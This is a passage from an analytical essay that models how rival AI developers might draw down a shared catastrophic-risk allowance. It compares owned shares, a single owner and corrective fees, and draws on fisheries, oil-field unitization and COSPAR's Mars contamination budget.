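Anthropic replies that a responsible developer can't remove its share of the danger by stopping. If it paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose the ability to do safety research. According to the policy, this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

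This reply is partly convincing, because one company's restraint may do little to slow the others. But a pause would make the world less safe only if rivals carried on and the developer's safety work reduced their risk by more than its own systems add. In the partly shared example, that means a reduction of more than 0.2 percentage points. Anthropic has promised to describe such benefits when it relies on marginal risk, but they would be at least as hard to quantify as the risk itself.

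### Draws that depend on other draws

Under a marginal-risk clause, one developer's larger draw can permit another to draw more even if the balance hasn't changed, which doesn't happen in the fish war.

Suppose four of five developers would each keep to the planner's 1 basis point in the first year, while the fifth draws 10, for a total of 14. If the four each add half a basis point for every one the fifth draws, they draw 6 each and the total rises to 34. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival would limit this escalation. If protection translates directly into lower risk, the four would each have to stay below 10 under such a promise, and two developers who both made it couldn't keep overtaking each other. But a more capable system may carry more risk despite better safeguards.

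In Polborn's model of fully shared failures, players choose how powerful and unrestricted to make a technology, and everyone suffers a catastrophe if anyone passes an unknown threshold. Only the least restrained player's choice affects the risk, so a more careful player can loosen its restrictions up to that level and improve its chances of winning without adding to the danger. In equilibrium, all players therefore choose the same level. The player that values winning most determines which levels are possible, and no restraint at all is always one of them.

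In that model, the cautious players do no extra harm by catching up. Likewise, if all five developers' risks come from one shared flaw, the true total in the example is still the fifth developer's 10 basis points, and the other four add nothing by drawing 6 instead of 1. If the risks are independent, those four developers have used an extra 20 basis points, a fifth of the allowance. A developer that invokes a marginal-risk clause has to judge which case applies, and has a commercial reason to conclude that the risks are shared.

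## Dividing the allowance into owned shares, or giving it one owner

A regulator that could measure each developer's draw could give each developer its own share of the allowance. Suppose each of the five developers in the running example owns 20 of the 100 basis points. No other developer can use that share, and whatever the owner doesn't use this year is still available next year.

A developer that saves a basis point now keeps all of it for later, as it did under binding schedules. With logarithmic benefits and a discount factor of 0.95, it therefore draws 5% of its remaining share each year. Each of the five developers draws 1 basis point in the first year, for a total of 5, as on the planner's path. If they were racing for a common pool, they would draw a total of 20.8 basis points that year.

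When each developer owns a share of the allowance, the number of developers no longer affects how fast they use it. For any curvature of benefits η, each owner draws a fraction 1 − β^(1/η) of its share each year, the same fraction the planner would draw from the whole allowance. When η is 0.5, this fraction is 9.75%, whereas five rivals drawing on a common pool would use 95% of it in the first year.

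Unlike a developer with a binding schedule, an owner doesn't have to commit to anything. If it learns that its next system is more dangerous than it thought, it can wait, and its rivals cannot use the allowance it saves.

No published paper appears to work this out for AI risk, but *Common Property Resources, Storage Facilities and Ownership Structures* (Sinn, 1984) does so for oil. It models companies with neighbouring holdings, where some of the oil that one company leaves in the ground seeps away to the others. The companies sell their oil at the efficient rate if there is no seepage, but too early if there is any. When there is seepage, they even pay to store pumped oil in tanks, although leaving it in the ground would cost the industry nothing. The closest AI equivalent to the stored oil would be a dangerous model that a company trains early and then shelves to secure its part of the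 allowance.

### What trading adds

Equal shares suit identical developers. Suppose there are only two developers, and A gets three times as much benefit as B from any given draw. The planner would give A 75 basis points and B 25. If each owns 50 and they can trade, A buys 25 from B, because A values each basis point more than B does until A holds three times as many. Without trading, they would need an allowance of 1.14% to get the same total benefit that they get from 1% with trading.

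Trading can also raise the true total risk if the regulator misjudges a developer's risk. If A and B each own 50 basis points and are alike except that the regulator underestimates A's risk by half, each basis point A owns covers two real ones, and the true total is 150 instead of 100. With an η of 0.5, A would then buy about 17 basis points from B, because they are worth more to A, and the true total would rise to 167. With logarithmic benefits they wouldn't trade, because the error doesn't change what an extra basis point is worth to A. When η is below 1, a market in shares therefore moves risk towards the developer whose risk the regulator has underestimated most.

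Developers may also differ in patience. When a developer with a discount factor of 0.95 raced one with a factor of 0.80, the more patient one got only 17 of the 100 basis points. A planner maximizing their combined benefits would have given it 80. Equal ownership gives it 50 that its rival cannot use, which is still below the planner's 80 but much closer.

### Outsiders and insecure shares

Owned shares only restrain developers who respect them. Suppose a sixth developer, perhaps in another country, ignores the shares and draws what it likes, and the regulator holds the total at 1% by cutting everyone else's shares in proportion. The five owners no longer race each other, but as a group they race the outsider. The formula for two rivals applies, so the outsider and the group of owners each draw 4.8% of the remaining allowance in a year, and the outsider ends up with half of it. That is still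 better than a race between six, which would use 24% a year. If the regulator doesn't cut the shares, the owners have no reason to hurry, but the total goes over 1%. Keeping foreign developers inside such a system would probably require national shares, which governments once discussed for the risk of contaminating Mars.

Owners also need to believe that they will keep what they save. Suppose there is a chance q each year that a government cancels all unused shares. A basis point saved is then worth something next year only with probability 1 − q, and each owner draws a fraction

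1 − β(1 − q)

of its share. With a 10% yearly chance of cancellation, that is 14.5% instead of 5%. With a chance of one in six, it is 20.8%, exactly the rate at which five rivals use up a common pool. The match is no accident, because each of those five rivals expects the other four to take a sixth of whatever it saves.

A deadline is worse still. If everyone knows that unused shares will lapse after three years, an owner uses 35% of its share in the first year. A predictable trim of every share, say by 5% each year, doesn't change the fraction an owner uses when benefits are logarithmic. Losing part of what it saves gives the owner less reason to save, but having less later gives it more reason to, and the two effects cancel. A regulator that must reclaim some of the allowance therefore does less damage by trimming every share on a known schedule than by threatening to cancel shares entirely.

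Economists have studied this since 1975, when Ngo Van Long published a paper on natural resources whose owners fear expropriation. Van der Ploeg, in *Benefits of Rent Sharing in Dynamic Resource Games*, credits it with starting a huge literature. Insecurity can also slow extraction. Isaksen and Richter (2018), in *Tragedy, property rights, and the commons*, point out that an owner who fears confiscation may never make the investment that extraction requires, and they cite empirical work by Bohn and Deacon that found both effects. An AI company that expected to lose its share might hesitate to build a data centre costing billions, but one that had already paid for the data centre would hurry to use its share.

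### The danger that ownership leaves out

If developer A owns a share of the allowance, developer B can't use it. But A is still exposed to any catastrophe B causes, which would make A's unused basis points worthless.

Let h be the probability that A's rivals cause a catastrophe this year. A benefits from saving only if they don't, so with logarithmic benefits it cannot gain by moving risk between years when

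1/(this year's draw) = β(1 − h)/(next year's draw)

For small h, this is nearly the same as adding h to A's discount rate. A's own risk does not hurry it in this way, because delaying a risky release also delays the danger, and the extra year of safety roughly makes up for the chance that A never gets to make the release. Unlike a planner, A cannot delay the other developers' releases.

With an enforced allowance of 1%, the effect is tiny. A's four rivals draw 4 basis points in the first year and less each year after that, which raises A's first draw from 5% of its share to 5.02%. If the allowance were 50%, counted by adding up the yearly risks, each owner's first draw would be about 6.1% of its share, so all five would start more than a fifth too fast. If rivals carried a constant 10% yearly risk, which no small allowance would permit, an owner would draw 14.5% of its share, the same as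 under a 10% yearly chance of confiscation.

Owned shares therefore solve nearly all of the depletion problem when the total allowance is small, and less of it when the total is large. A fee on each draw, equal to the expected loss to the other owners, could in principle solve the rest.

### What happened in fisheries

Since the late 1970s, many fisheries have switched from a single cap on the total catch to catch shares, which divide that total among fishermen, companies or communities. Under a single cap, the season closes for everyone once the fleet has landed the total. This is the capped common pool of the running example, except that the pool refills every year. In *Slowing the race to fish*, an essay about their research, Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith write that such a cap saves fish for the future but still leaves fishermen with an incentive to race, and can make the race worse.

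*Catch shares slow the race to fish* (2017) covers 39 American fisheries that introduced catch shares. It matches each one with a similar fishery that did not change its rules at the same time, and compares how the two spread their catches over the months. Birkenbach reports in *Research highlight* that fishermen with catch shares took, on average, about one month longer to land 80% of the total. The season became shorter in a handful of fisheries, mostly those for low-priced species that fishermen caught alongside more valuable ones. The fishermen probably finished catching the cheap fish early to leave time for the expensive ones. An AI regulator that gave out separate shares for, say, biological and cyber risks might see something similar.

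A month is a modest gain, but it is direct evidence on timing, which is what matters for an allowance with a fixed total. The better-known evidence concerns the survival of fish stocks. Costello, Gaines and Lynham's *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (2008) covers 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003, of which 121 had adopted tradable quotas. A fishery counted as collapsed when its catch fell below 10% of its highest recorded catch. By 2003, about 27% of the world's fisheries had collapsed by this measure, and the rate among those with tradable quotas was about half that of the others.

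Governments may have introduced quotas where fish were already doing well. Costello and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing fisheries in the same ecosystems or with related species. They found that each year under tradable quotas lowered the chance of collapse by roughly half a percentage point, enough to cancel the worsening trend elsewhere.

Isaksen and Richter were not convinced that this established cause and effect. Using data from more than 170 national fishing zones and 800 species, they found that fisheries which later adopted quotas had already been developing differently from the rest. They adjusted for other changes over time and used a country's quotas for things like forests, water and pollution to isolate the part of its fishing policy that didn't depend on the state of its fish. Quotas still lowered the probability of collapse, by around 7% to 8% on average, but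 the benefit took about a decade to appear. It was greater where owners could trade their quotas, where the law protected ownership well and where the fish reproduced quickly.

Trading and secure ownership carry over from fisheries to AI, but reproduction doesn't, because a risk allowance never regrows. For the same reason, one of the usual explanations for the success of catch shares doesn't apply to AI. A fisherman who owns 2% of every future catch has a reason to lobby for caution, because his quota is worth more when there are more fish. A developer that owns 20% of a risk allowance would gain if the regulator raised the allowance from 1% to 2%, and most of the extra danger would fall on other people. Owners of shares in AI risk might well lobby for a larger allowance.

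### A single owner

A merger, a consortium or a public project could put the whole allowance under one manager. With a discount factor of 0.95, that manager would draw 5% of the allowance a year. It would also take account of the full harm a catastrophe would do to all the developers involved, so the externality from rivals' hazards would disappear. The regulator would need to estimate only one total, and wouldn't have to decide how to split the risk from a flaw that several developers share.

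Much of this depends on the owner's patience. A sole owner with a discount factor of 0.80 would draw 20% a year, almost as much as the combined draw of five rivals with factors of 0.95. A public project could easily be that impatient if the government in power expected to lose control of it. Van der Ploeg finds that a faction in power extracts a resource faster when a rival threatens to replace it and the two don't share the proceeds equally.

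Economists more often worry that a single owner will use a resource too slowly. Harstad and Liski find that private ownership reverses the usual distortions of a common pool. An owner with market power holds back supply to keep prices up, and so tends to sell too little early on. Their benchmark counts the benefit to customers as well as to the seller.

Suppose each basis point of risk lets a company sell one unit of AI services, and the price starts at 100 and falls by 1 for each unit sold in a period. There are two five-year periods, and a benefit in the second counts 0.77 times as much as one in the first. With an allowance of 100 basis points, a planner who counts customers' benefits would use about 56 in the first period and 44 in the second. A monopolist considers the revenue each extra unit adds rather than its price, and would use 50 in each period. If the allowance were 120, the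 monopolist would still use 50 in each period and leave 20 unused.

Leaving a sixth of a field's oil in the ground is wasteful, but the 20 unused basis points of a risk allowance are a danger that nobody ran, and people outside the industry may be glad of that. A monopolist also isn't always slower than the planner. Harstad and Liski prove that it follows the planner's path exactly if it uses the whole stock and demand responds equally strongly to a given percentage change in price at every level of sales. In their model of a seller and a customer who can invest in a substitute, the seller saves more of the resource for later because the promise of plentiful supply discourages the customer from investing. A sole AI developer might hold back for a similar and less welcome reason, to keep customers from developing safer alternatives.

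The larger objection to a single owner is political. One organisation would control all of the most capable AI systems, and customers, employees and governments would have no competitor to turn to. The regulator would depend on that organisation's own account of its risks, with no rival's figures to check it against. A small group could also use AI to dominate everyone else, and a risk allowance does not count this danger because humans would still be in control of AI.

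For an allowance of 1%, that gives up a lot for very little gain, because secure shares already bring five developers' first-year draws to within about half a percent of the planner's. A sole owner makes more sense if the accepted risk is very large, or if no regulator can measure and enforce separate shares.

### Why oil companies often failed to combine

Sinn notes that imperfect property rights give companies strong incentives to merge, but they also give each company an incentive to stay out while the others merge. Suppose four of the five developers form a consortium and the fifth stays out. The formula for two rivals applies again, so the fifth gets half of the allowance. Even though the allowance now runs down faster, the fifth does as well as if it had joined for an equal share of an allowance nearly twice as large. Each of the four does as badly as if all five had joined but the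 allowance were about half as large. All five still do far better in a complete consortium than in the original race.

American oil companies had this problem for most of the twentieth century. Several firms usually held leases above the same reservoir, and the law gave the oil to whoever pumped it first. The remedy, called unitization, is to let one firm run the whole field and divide the profits by a formula. *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1985) cites a trade journal's estimate that in some types of field, early unitization would recover two to five times as much oil. Racing firms also drilled too many wells. At the Slaughter field in west Texas, which companies could agree to unitize only in 28 separate parts, they sank 427 wells along the internal boundaries to stop oil from crossing them, at a cost of more than $150 million.

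Companies were generally slow to agree, even though they had so much to gain. Wiggins and Libecap (1985), in *Oil field unitization*, traced the failures mainly to information that one side had and the other lacked. A company that has drilled on its lease has its own view of how much oil is there, which others cannot check. It refuses to join if the formula undervalues its lease and keeps quiet if the formula overvalues it. At the Prentice field, also in west Texas, the companies' estimates of the rock's porosity differed by 60% to 100%, which helped delay an agreement for nine years.

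Libecap and Wiggins compared three states with different rules.

| State | Who had to agree, and when | Output from fully unitized fields, 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (mostly federal land) | A majority, usually before anyone found oil | 82% |
| Oklahoma | Holders of 63% of the acreage, after development | 38% |
| Texas | Everyone, after development | 20% |

After adjusting for the size of the fields and how depleted they were, Libecap and Wiggins attribute 59 percentage points of the 1975 gap between Wyoming and Texas to the difference in rules. Three states are a small sample, and the federal government also offered longer leases and an exemption from acreage limits to companies that combined. But those rewards can't be the main explanation, because they were also available on older federal fields, where companies had drilled before they negotiated, and talks there dragged on or collapsed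 just as they did in Texas.

Before drilling, all the leases looked much alike, so companies could agree on a simple formula without knowing whom it would favour. But the leading AI developers already know roughly how they compare, and each has private information about its next model. Any of them that expected to pull ahead would want more than an equal share of a consortium, and the others would have no way to check its reasons.

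Compulsion can help, as Oklahoma's 63% rule did, but a legislature has to approve it first. Libecap and Wiggins found that the firms that refused to join voluntarily also opposed laws that would have forced them to. These were often small companies with very productive leases. They could gain a lot from a better formula, and the damage from delay affected them little because they had little acreage elsewhere on the field. A small AI company with one outstanding project might behave the same way. *The Economic Evolution of Petroleum Property Rights in the United States* discusses oil agreements that make bargaining easier by setting separate terms for different parts of a field or phases of extraction. A consortium of AI developers could similarly fix shares for a few years at a time, but developers would then have a reason to improve their position before each new round.

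### The rush before a limit takes effect

However a regulator divides the allowance, it will probably announce the plan some time in advance, and developers can act before it starts.

McDermott, Meng and colleagues (2019), in *The blue paradox*, studied what fishing fleets did in this position. The Pacific nation of Kiribati closed the Phoenix Islands Protected Area, a stretch of ocean about the size of California, to commercial fishing on January 1, 2015. Around September 2013, people had begun to search online for news of a closure. McDermott and colleagues used satellite tracking to compare fishing there with fishing around Kiribati's other islands, 500 to 1,000 kilometres away. Fishing in the two areas followed nearly identical trends until August 2013. Fishing in the area due to close then rose by 130% relative to the other, before falling almost to zero when the ban began. The extra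 fishing equalled what the ban prevented in its first year and a half.

The rush surprised them, because boats in an open fishery should already have been fishing until no profit was left. They suggest, as one explanation, that access rules and local knowledge gave the fleets something close to property rights in the area. Each fleet increased its fishing roughly in proportion to how much it had fished there before. AI developers face high costs of entry, which makes them more like those fleets than like boats in an open fishery.

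Boats do not always rush to fish an area before it closes. *Fishing activity before closure, during closure, and after reopening* (Lynham, 2022) examines a protected area off the American east coast that closed to most fishing in November 2016, two months after the closure was announced. Tuna boats appeared there in those two months, but they also became more active just outside the boundary, so good fishing conditions were the simpler explanation. The squid and mackerel fleets were out of season. More than 99% of the three fleets' fishing took place elsewhere, so they had little to lose from the closure. By contrast, a limit on frontier AI would cover its developers' most valuable work, and if negotiating it took as long as most legislation does, they would have far more than two months' notice.

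The rush would be worse if the regulator handed out shares according to past use, since early draws would then also bring a larger share. Suppose it plans to divide the 100 basis points in proportion to each developer's draw in the year before the limit starts, and that each of the five is drawing 4.2 basis points. A developer that raises its draw to 5.2 while the others keep theirs the same increases its share from 20 basis points to 23.6. The extra basis point of risk it takes doesn't count against the allowance, because the limit isn't yet in force. If all five respond by doubling their draws, each still ends up with 20, and the world has run an additional 21 basis points of risk, equal to about a fifth of the allowance, without any developer gaining a larger share.

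Allocating shares by past use would also penalize a developer for having paused over safety concerns and give a larger share to one that had released systems carelessly. Basing the shares on a year that ended before anyone discussed the limit removes the incentive to rush, but the shares are still unfair. This choice of year also gives companies in any industry without a limit a reason to build up a record of use in case one comes.

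Equal shares avoid both problems, but only if the regulator fixes the list of recipients at the same time. Otherwise a company could set up a second developer to claim a second share. The regulator could also auction the shares, which would make developers pay for them. Any allocation rule should not depend on something developers can still change after they hear about it. McDermott and colleagues recommend that governments spend less time designing a reserve, but a limit on AI risk would need years of measurement work before it could be divided. The regulator could still decide how to allocate the shares at the start of that work and set their size at the end.

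## The Mars contamination budget shared by rival space powers

Rival powers have shared a probability allowance before. In the late 1960s the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international body of scientists, limited the chance of contaminating Mars with microbes from Earth to 1 in 1,000, or 10 basis points. The limit covered all countries' flights together for the whole period in which people would search the planet for life, so one country's risky mission left less of the allowance for the others.

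Scientists worried that microbes from Earth might destroy Martian life or be mistaken for it. *Contamination of Mars* (Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg, 1967) estimated that a single microbe reproducing once a month could, if nothing else limited its growth, make Martian soil about as dense with microbes as Earth's in less than a decade.

### How COSPAR arrived at 1 in 1,000

Histories date the limit to 1964, 1966 or 1969, largely because COSPAR reached it in steps. In May 1964 it accepted interim standards for individual spacecraft. A lander was to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying a single live organism, and an unsterilised flyby or orbiter at most a 3 in 100,000 chance of hitting Mars by accident. *When Biospheres Collide* (Meltzer, 2011), a history of NASA's efforts to protect other planets, reports that a COSPAR subcommittee recommended the overall limit of 1 in 1,000 in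 May 1966 and that NASA made it policy in September 1967. COSPAR formally agreed to the limit in 1969, for a period ending in 1988, according to the National Academies' *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection*.

In *Planetary Quarantine*, Hall dates the overall limit to 1964. A mistake here would be surprising, because he ran NASA's quarantine programme and sat on the 1964 study group. The figure was already in the calculations by then. The astronomer Carl Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman, whose analysis lay behind the 1964 standards, had aimed for a 99.9% chance of finishing the experiments before anyone contaminated Mars.

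The 1964 and 1969 figures measure different things, although Tennen's *Evolution of the Planetary Protection Policy* treats the second as a revision of the first. The 1964 figure limited the chance that a lander carried a live organism, which could contaminate Mars only if it got out and survived. The 1964 standard also set no limit on the combined risk from all landers. If sixty landers had each just met it, the chance that at least one carried a live organism to Mars would have been about 0.6%. With six hundred landers, it would have been about 6%.

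None of these numbers was based on an estimate of the harm a contaminated Mars would do. Participants at a 1962 NASA conference adopted 1 in 10,000 as a goal after L. D. Jaffe of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory estimated that the best sterilisation methods could do no better. When the 1964 study group met in Florence, each member present gave his best guess for every quantity in the formula, and the group settled on a figure through discussion. The Soviet member, A. A. Imshenetskii, was ill and did not attend. Steg and Cornell's *Biological Losses and the Quarantine Policy for Mars* later weighed the damage from contamination against the data lost when missions fail, and concluded that the requirements might be too strict.

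### National shares

COSPAR gave the United States 4.4 of the 10 basis points, the Soviet Union another 4.4, and all other countries 1.2 between them. Each country then divided its share among its own missions. With separate shares, the two superpowers had no reason to race each other for the allowance. The other countries' 1.2 basis points were still a common pool, so two newcomers with Mars programmes could in principle have raced for them.

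The shares had no legal force. Tennen describes COSPAR's rules as scientific self-regulation. Article IX of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, quoted in *The Scientific/Legal Implications of Planetary Protection and Exobiology* (Sterns, 1999), obliges states only to avoid "harmful contamination" and gives no number, although *A Proposed New Policy for Planetary Protection* (Barengoltz, Bergstrom and colleagues, 1981) attributes the 1 in 1,000 figure to a 1967 treaty.

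A NASA planetary quarantine officer divided the American share by mission type and the number of similar flights NASA expected. A contractor kept a running account of the probability that past missions had contaminated each planet. Hall lists allocations of 0.45 basis points for Mariner 4, which flew past Mars in 1965, and 1 basis point for each of the two Viking missions of 1975. The Viking missions therefore took 45% of the American share.

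The officer had to guess how many missions would follow. Sagan and Coleman assumed 60 landers and 30 flybys and orbiters, carrying 1,200 biological experiments in total. *Relationship of Planetary Quarantine to Biological Search Strategy* (Levinthal, Lederberg and Sagan, 1968) confirms that the COSPAR standard allowed for as many as 60 missions to settle whether Mars had life. Dividing 10 basis points evenly among 90 flights would have given each flight 0.11, a ninth of what each Viking got. By 1988 the United States had landed only the two Vikings. An even division would have forced NASA to sterilise them far more thoroughly to reserve part of the allowance for missions that never flew.

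NASA first gave each Viking 0.72 basis points, then raised the figure to 1 because, Meltzer writes, earlier Mariner missions to Mars had succeeded. Presumably NASA could reassign the risk set aside for a probe once it had safely passed the planet. This keeps the chance that someone has already contaminated Mars, or soon will, within the limit, but not the total risk taken over the years. If NASA had used its whole 4.4 basis points ten times, and got them back each time because nothing went wrong, it would have run a total risk of 44 basis points.

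### One mission's limit

NASA turned each allocation into an engineering requirement with a formula from Sagan and Coleman:

chance of contamination ≈ m × P

Here m is the average number of live organisms that the spacecraft releases on Mars, and P is the chance that any one of them survives, multiplies and spreads over a significant part of the planet. Harrison and North note that Sagan and Coleman offered no justification for the formula, and they reconstruct one. If k organisms escape and their fates are independent, the chance that none of them takes hold is (1 − P)^k, which is close to 1 − kP when P is very small. Averaging over the possible values of k gives 1 − mP. (Their objection to the independence assumption is the problem of linked failures.)

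Each Viking had to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of contaminating Mars. In 1970 the Space Science Board, which advised NASA, also recommended 1 in 10,000 for P, the chance that a single released organism would contaminate the planet. Dividing the first figure by the second gives m = 1, so each Viking could release an average of one live organism.

To find m, NASA multiplied the number of microbes aboard by the fraction that would survive sterilisation, survive the flight, reach the surface and get out of the spacecraft. A Viking lander could have up to 300,000 heat-resistant spores on its surfaces before sterilisation, and baking cut that to about 30. To meet the limit, no more than one in 30 of the remaining spores could survive the trip and escape. Without baking, the limit would have been one in 300,000. The spacecraft also carried microbes sealed inside its materials, which nobody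 could count without taking it apart. Meltzer reports that estimates for a Viking-type capsule ranged from 100,000 to 1 billion organisms, enough to change the baking time by more than 20 hours.

P was even harder to determine. The table shows how many organisms a mission with 1 basis point could release under different estimates of P. The last three estimates come from a report that NASA commissioned from the National Research Council after Viking.

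| Source of the estimate | Chance that a released organism takes hold | Average number a mission may release |
|---|---|---|
| Jaffe, early 1960s | about 1 | 0.0001 |
| Space Science Board, 1970 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 1978 report, polar caps | 1 in 10 million | 1,000 |
| 1978 report, below the surface elsewhere | 1 in 100 million | 10,000 |
| 1978 report, on the surface elsewhere | less than 1 in 10 billion | more than 1 million |

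By the last estimate, the risk would have been under 0.3 basis points even if an unbaked Viking lander had spilled all 300,000 spores on open ground, whereas by the first, releasing any spores would have exceeded the limit.

Engineers knew they were working beyond what they could test. In *The Voyager Planetary Quarantine Model*, a study for an earlier planned Mars mission also called Voyager, Chamberlain (1967) conceded that the chance of having overlooked a significant route to contamination might well exceed the tiny probabilities set aside for the unexpected. He thought this was no reason to stop trying to meet the requirement. But his concern about overlooked routes applies more strongly to AI, because people know much less about the possible routes to a catastrophe than engineers knew about the ways a microbe could come off a spacecraft.

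### The argument about Soviet probes

In *Planetary Contamination II*, published in *Science* a year after the subcommittee recommended the overall limit, Murray, Davies and Eckman (1967) argued that American restraint was achieving very little. They thought that Soviet probes had probably already carried microbes to Mars and Venus and that more would follow. In their view, no American precaution, however costly, could bring the risk below the level the Soviets had set, and the United States could only avoid adding significantly to it. They compared the problem to fallout from nuclear tests, where one country's policy also has to reflect what others do, but they did not want to stop planetary exploration as one might stop testing.

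Their argument is partly right. Suppose Soviet flights carried a 1% risk, ten times the COSPAR limit, and the United States could cut its own risk from 10 basis points to its share of 4.4. If the risks are independent, the total falls from about 110 basis points to 104. This reduction of about 5.5 basis points is almost exactly what the cut would have achieved if no Soviet probe had ever flown, although it looks hardly worth the money when compared with the total. American restraint loses its value only if Mars was almost certainly contaminated already, or if the planet's own conditions determine whether microbes can spread there. In the second case, Soviet microbes would probably have overrun any Mars that could support American ones, and neither could have spread on a barren Mars.

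Murray and colleagues proposed that scientists estimate how many live organisms Soviet probes had already delivered and how many they would deliver over the next decade or so. The United States could then limit its own total to a set fraction of the Soviet one. If the fraction were a half and the Soviets ran a risk of 20 basis points, the Americans could run 10, for a total of 30. COSPAR's fixed shares would have limited the Americans to 4.4, for a total of 24.4. If the Soviets ran only 2, the proposed rule would limit the Americans to 1, well below their COSPAR share. The rule would therefore have been stricter than a fixed share when the rival was careful and looser when it was careless, the opposite of what a planner needs to stay within a fixed total. It does give a rival that cares about the total some reason to be careful, because each extra basis point the rival takes allows the United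 States another half.

The rule also needed information that the Soviets had not supplied. Murray and colleagues wanted every effort made to get details of the Zond 2 and Venus 3 missions, especially how the Soviets had sterilised them. If that failed, they saw "no logical alternative" to giving American engineers more freedom and accepting gas and other methods in place of heat where necessary. They would count on the reliability of American spacecraft to keep the American contribution well below the Soviet one. This is the weakest part of their case, because a country that doesn't know how much risk its rival has taken can't be sure that its own is smaller. The proposal would let a country relax its precautions because its rival was secretive.

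Sagan and colleagues replied that they had "very grave reservations" about this paper and a companion one, in which Horowitz and others argued that microbes sealed inside a spacecraft were unlikely to get out, or to grow if they did. Sagan and colleagues cited crashes, dust storms and briny pools as reasons to doubt this, and thought the probabilities were uncertain by factors of 100 or more. They refused to treat a risk of, say, 1 in 100 as zero when the stakes were so high, and held that the burden of proof must fall on whoever wants to relax a standard. By that principle, Soviet silence could not justify looser American rules.

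NASA kept to the stricter course and sterilized the Viking landers with heat. The Soviet side is harder to judge. Hall, drawing on a review by Soviet authors, wrote that quarantine officials in both countries strove to meet COSPAR's objectives. This account is much more favorable to the Soviets than the 1967 paper, but their efforts to meet the limit are not evidence that they met it.

### The end of the budget

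After the Viking missions to Mars, scientists lowered their estimates of the chance that microbes from Earth would grow there, but the new figures were as subjective as the old ones. The National Academies report that estimates varied by as much as a factor of ten billion between 1964 and 1978. Although COSPAR had fixed the allowable risk at one in a thousand, the amount of contamination this permitted could vary just as widely, depending on which experts NASA asked.

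In 1981, Barengoltz and colleagues, who worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and for NASA's contractor, complained that every new project had to negotiate its own requirements and often sought waivers. Mission allocations still depended on predictions of how many flights would follow. For the outer planets, the estimated chance that Earth microbes would grow there had fallen so far that projects could meet the limit without doing anything. Scientific bodies nonetheless implied that projects should at least use clean rooms, which was more than the limit required.

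Barengoltz and colleagues proposed dropping the probability from the basic policy and sorting missions into five categories by destination and type. Missions to places of no biological interest would have no requirements, and some others would need only paperwork. Mars flybys would need controlled trajectories and clean assembly. Landers would also need microbe counts and perhaps partial sterilisation, and the strictest rules would apply to anything returning to Earth. COSPAR adopted this approach in 1984. In a 1992 report, the National Research Council approved of the change and said that estimating the chance of contaminating Mars was "difficult, if not impossible".

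The categories were much easier to apply, but they do not limit the total risk across missions. A hundredth lander has to meet the same standard as the first. AI companies' capability thresholds do not limit total risk either. COSPAR replaced its overall limit with categories mainly because it could not measure the risk it was limiting. AI regulators who tried to move from thresholds to an overall limit would face the same difficulty.

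### How far the precedent reaches

COSPAR's experience shows that scientists from hostile powers can agree on a shared limit and how to divide it. In the middle of the Cold War, they gave the two leaders equal shares and left some for latecomers. Agreeing on the division seems to have been much easier than measuring what each mission used or finding out what the other side was doing. Almost at once, respectable scientists cited a rival's bad behaviour as a reason to relax their own precautions, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since written versions of that argument into their policies.

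The Mars case is weaker evidence that a shared allowance restrains anyone. NASA had its own reason to sterilise the Viking landers, because a probe looking for life might detect microbes it had carried from Earth. Contamination would mainly have harmed science, and the scientists who pressed for the limit were often the people whose experiments it protected. An AI company would lose a great deal in a catastrophe too, but most of the loss would fall on people who have no say in its releases.

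There was also no commercial race to Mars. The superpowers competed for the prestige of an early landing, but no company lost customers because a probe took longer to sterilise with heat. Sterilisation cost money and could damage equipment. After a series of failures in the Ranger programme of Moon probes, critics blamed it in part, and by 1963 NASA had stopped requiring it for lunar spacecraft. If engineers gave way under that much pressure, AI developers with billions in revenue at stake would probably push harder to relax safety limits.

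Only two space powers mattered, and on the American side a single agency also controlled the whole national share. Its quarantine officer could save part of that share for later missions without worrying that another American organisation would use it. A country with several AI companies would have to divide its share again among them. If it let three companies draw on the share freely, they would use 13.6% of what remained each year under the running example's assumptions, compared with the planner's 5%.

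Finally, the chance that a microbe grows on Mars depends on conditions there, and it was much the same for Soviet and American microbes. One good mission could improve everyone's estimates for decades, as the Viking missions did. An estimate of an AI model's danger, however, may be out of date by the next release, so a regulator would have to keep measuring for as long as the allowance lasted.

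## Charging for risk through fees, liability and prize sharing

COSPAR divided its Mars allowance into national shares. A regulator could instead leave an AI risk allowance as a common pool and charge developers for each basis point of risk they use. With the right charge, rivals would use the allowance at the planner's pace.

### The corrective fee

Suppose a developer's yearly benefit is the logarithm of its draw, as before, but measured in billions of dollars. A developer that draws 1 basis point in a year then values a small additional draw at $1 billion per basis point. The dollar scale is arbitrary and doesn't affect the proportions below.

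When x basis points remain, the planner has each of n developers draw (1 − β)x/n. At that level, using another basis point now is worth

n/((1 − β)x)

If a developer leaves that basis point in the pool, and everyone follows the planner's path from then on, its own discounted future benefits rise by

1/((1 − β)x)

Each of the other n − 1 developers gains the same amount. The planner counts all n gains, which together equal the value of using the basis point now. A developer counts only its own, so the fee has to make up the rest:

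fee per basis point = (n − 1)/((1 − β)x)

With n developers, the fee is (n − 1)/n of the marginal benefit, which is half with two developers and 80% with five. In the running example, five developers would pay $800 million per basis point in the first year. The fee then rises by about 5.3% a year as the allowance shrinks, doubling each time the remaining allowance halves.

Draws halve each time the fee doubles, so the five developers together always pay $4 billion a year. The government can therefore promise each of them a fixed yearly refund of $800 million, which is what each pays on the planner's path. The refund must not depend on actual revenue. If each developer got back a fifth of the revenue, it would recover 20 cents of every dollar it paid, and the fee would have to start at $1 billion to have the same effect.

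In this model, racing is so wasteful when there are five developers that each would prefer the fee even if the government kept the money, although much of the gain comes in the distant future. Two developers lose less by racing, so they would rather race than pay a fee with no refund.

The regulator doesn't need to get the fee exactly right, which is reassuring because nobody knows what a basis point of risk is worth to an AI company. The planner would use 5% of the remaining allowance each year. Five rivals use 20.8% with no fee, 8.2% with a fee half the correct size, and 2.8% with a fee twice the correct size.

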